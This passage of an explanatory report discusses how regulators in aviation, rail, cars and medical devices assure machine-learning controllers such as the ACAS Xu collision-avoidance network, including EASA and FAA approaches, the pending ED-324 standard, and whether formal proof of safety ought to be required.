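With a million test states and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.12%. A network that has collisions in a small region could still meet an objective of this kind, because the bound limits the size of the region but doesn't show whether it exists.

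EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project to find out which methods are practicable, and ACAS Xu was one of its three test cases. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that some measures used in generalisation bounds improve as real generalisation worsens. They also tested ways to judge whether a data set is complete and representative. None worked alone, and experts had to interpret all the results carefully. ACAS Xu is an easy case in this respect, because the table supplies a correct answer at every grid point and the only missing data lie between those points.

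EASA is now turning these ideas into rules. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to the rules for each field of aviation, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements. Until that work is finished, the general specifications do not provide a complete route to approval for a collision-avoidance network.

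EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and Level 3, "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent. Level 3 includes an unmanned aircraft that turns by itself to avoid a collision, with nobody able to intervene, and designers have tried to produce avoidance logic directly by reinforcement learning. Before this draft appeared, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos argued that existing rules offered no adequate way to show that such systems comply.

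A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of the draft. By its account, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to keep the uncertainty bounded and managed. The draft also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit", under which a system that makes flying safer overall may qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

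### Europe, America and an unfinished standard

The FAA started later and works project by project. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Under its principles, developers should use existing processes where they are adequate, begin with low-criticality functions, and freeze the network before it flies. Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for that product.

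Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Like the ACAS Xu prototype, it replaces something that needs more computing resources, in this case a slow algorithm. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved the method for showing compliance. But the function is only Level D, because a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion. This experience does not settle what evidence would be enough for a network whose advice must be followed within seconds.

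EASA's objectives follow the network's development, from collecting data to installation, while the FAA focuses more on the finished network. The FAA has discussed six characteristics with industry: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. A proof about a trained network would fit the FAA's approach better, because it holds however the network was developed, but neither authority requires such a proof. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a report in the US government's transport repository, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

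A joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner SAE International calls ARP6983, is supposed to bring the approaches together. Its target date has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once planned publication for December 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 and reported that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and an analysis of reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

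The first edition will cover only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and only up to Level C. EASA has also said that it will not accept learned components at Levels A and B at first. The prototype networks meet the training condition because they learned from a table before flight, but manufacturers have usually developed TCAS software to Level B. On present plans, a network that replaced the TCAS logic would therefore fall outside the standard, even with a complete proof. The committee chose these limits out of caution about a new technology. Its slides also describe safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is far from a claim about every state.

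### Trains, cars and insulin pumps

Railways have made the most use of formal proof. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128 (replaced by EN 50716 in 2023), "highly recommends" it at the two highest safety levels, and a developer who does without it must justify the alternative. For the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers wrote the safety-critical software in a mathematical notation and proved nearly 28,000 conditions about it. Later testing found no faults in the proved parts. The proofs cover every input that the specification allows, however long the software runs. Such proof is easier for trains than for aircraft, because a train moves along a line and stopping it nearly always makes it safe. Engineers also wrote the Line 14 software from requirements, so the example does not show that a trained network could be proved safe in the same way.

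For automated cars, some rules make claims about every situation of a certain kind, while the evidence comes mostly from tests. UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane, says that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also defines one case exactly. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid it whenever the time to collision, at the closing speed $v$, exceeds

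$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

with $v$ in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for a delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. Like the safe regions for aircraft, the formula leaves out states from which nobody could be expected to prevent a collision, and it assumes that the other vehicle has been visible for long enough and holds its speed. An engineer could try to prove that a controller satisfies it. The regulation instead asks for an audit of the manufacturer's safety case, tests on a track and a drive on public roads.

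The wider standards for cars don't require proof either. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misreading a shadow. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and find enough of the unknown ones to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable too. A starting state that leads to a collision but that nobody sampled is an unknown hazardous scenario. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to machine learning and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the data, the training and the tests.

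The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Aviation's target for each possible failure is a hundred times stricter, but there are about 100 such failures, so together they could cause one catastrophe per 10 million hours. That is the same figure, although an aircraft accident may kill far more people than a car crash.

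Automated insulin delivery is closer to the problem of the controller in a loop, because a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm chooses a dose, and the dose changes the next reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical data that represent the intended patients and the situations in which they will use the device. It can also require data collection after sale to watch for rare harm, but it does not require proof. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator with 300 virtual patients as a substitute for animal trials.

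A main trial of Control-IQ, an automated insulin-dosing system, followed 112 users for six months, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. With 56 patient-years of data, the $3/N$ rule gives a 95% upper limit of about five episodes per 100 patient-years. But users' time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while a comparison group stayed at 59%. Regulators could weigh this measured benefit against a small remaining risk, and patients also face risks without the device.

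### Would a demand for proof improve safety?

Supporters of stricter rules can point to what the other evidence has missed. A typical simulation test would probably have passed the prototype in encounters with changing vertical separation, but the attempted proof quickly found collisions, including some that the controller itself caused. Jeannin and colleagues never verified ACAS X as a whole, but their counterexamples still led its developers to improve the table. A rule that accepts averages also gives a manufacturer little reason to look for the rare starting states that a search could find with little effort.

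One argument against requiring proof of zero collisions is that it would have excluded ACAS X, since sensors are noisy and some intruders cannot be escaped. Aircraft would have kept the older rules of TCAS. Such a requirement could do more harm in small private aircraft. In the United States, these collide about once every 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for large jets, partly because few of them carry a collision-avoidance system. A cheap system that rarely fails could save lives there, but requiring proof might leave their pilots without one.

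Another objection is cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concern that complying with EASA's proposal could slow development, although the proposal does not require proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate European and American procedures could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They work for manufacturers and so have an interest in cheaper approval, but the duplication they describe is real.

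Much of the disagreement would disappear if regulators required applicants to attempt a proof of safety but did not require the proof to succeed. An applicant would state the assumptions and search for collisions under them with a sound method. For every counterexample, the applicant would explain whether the controller caused the collision, whether any manoeuvre could have prevented it, and what has changed in the design since. This is practical for controllers with five inputs. Bak and Tran's longest successful search took about half an hour on one server. The requirement would be much less useful for a network that steers by camera images, because nobody can yet list the possible inputs or describe mathematically what an intruder looks like.
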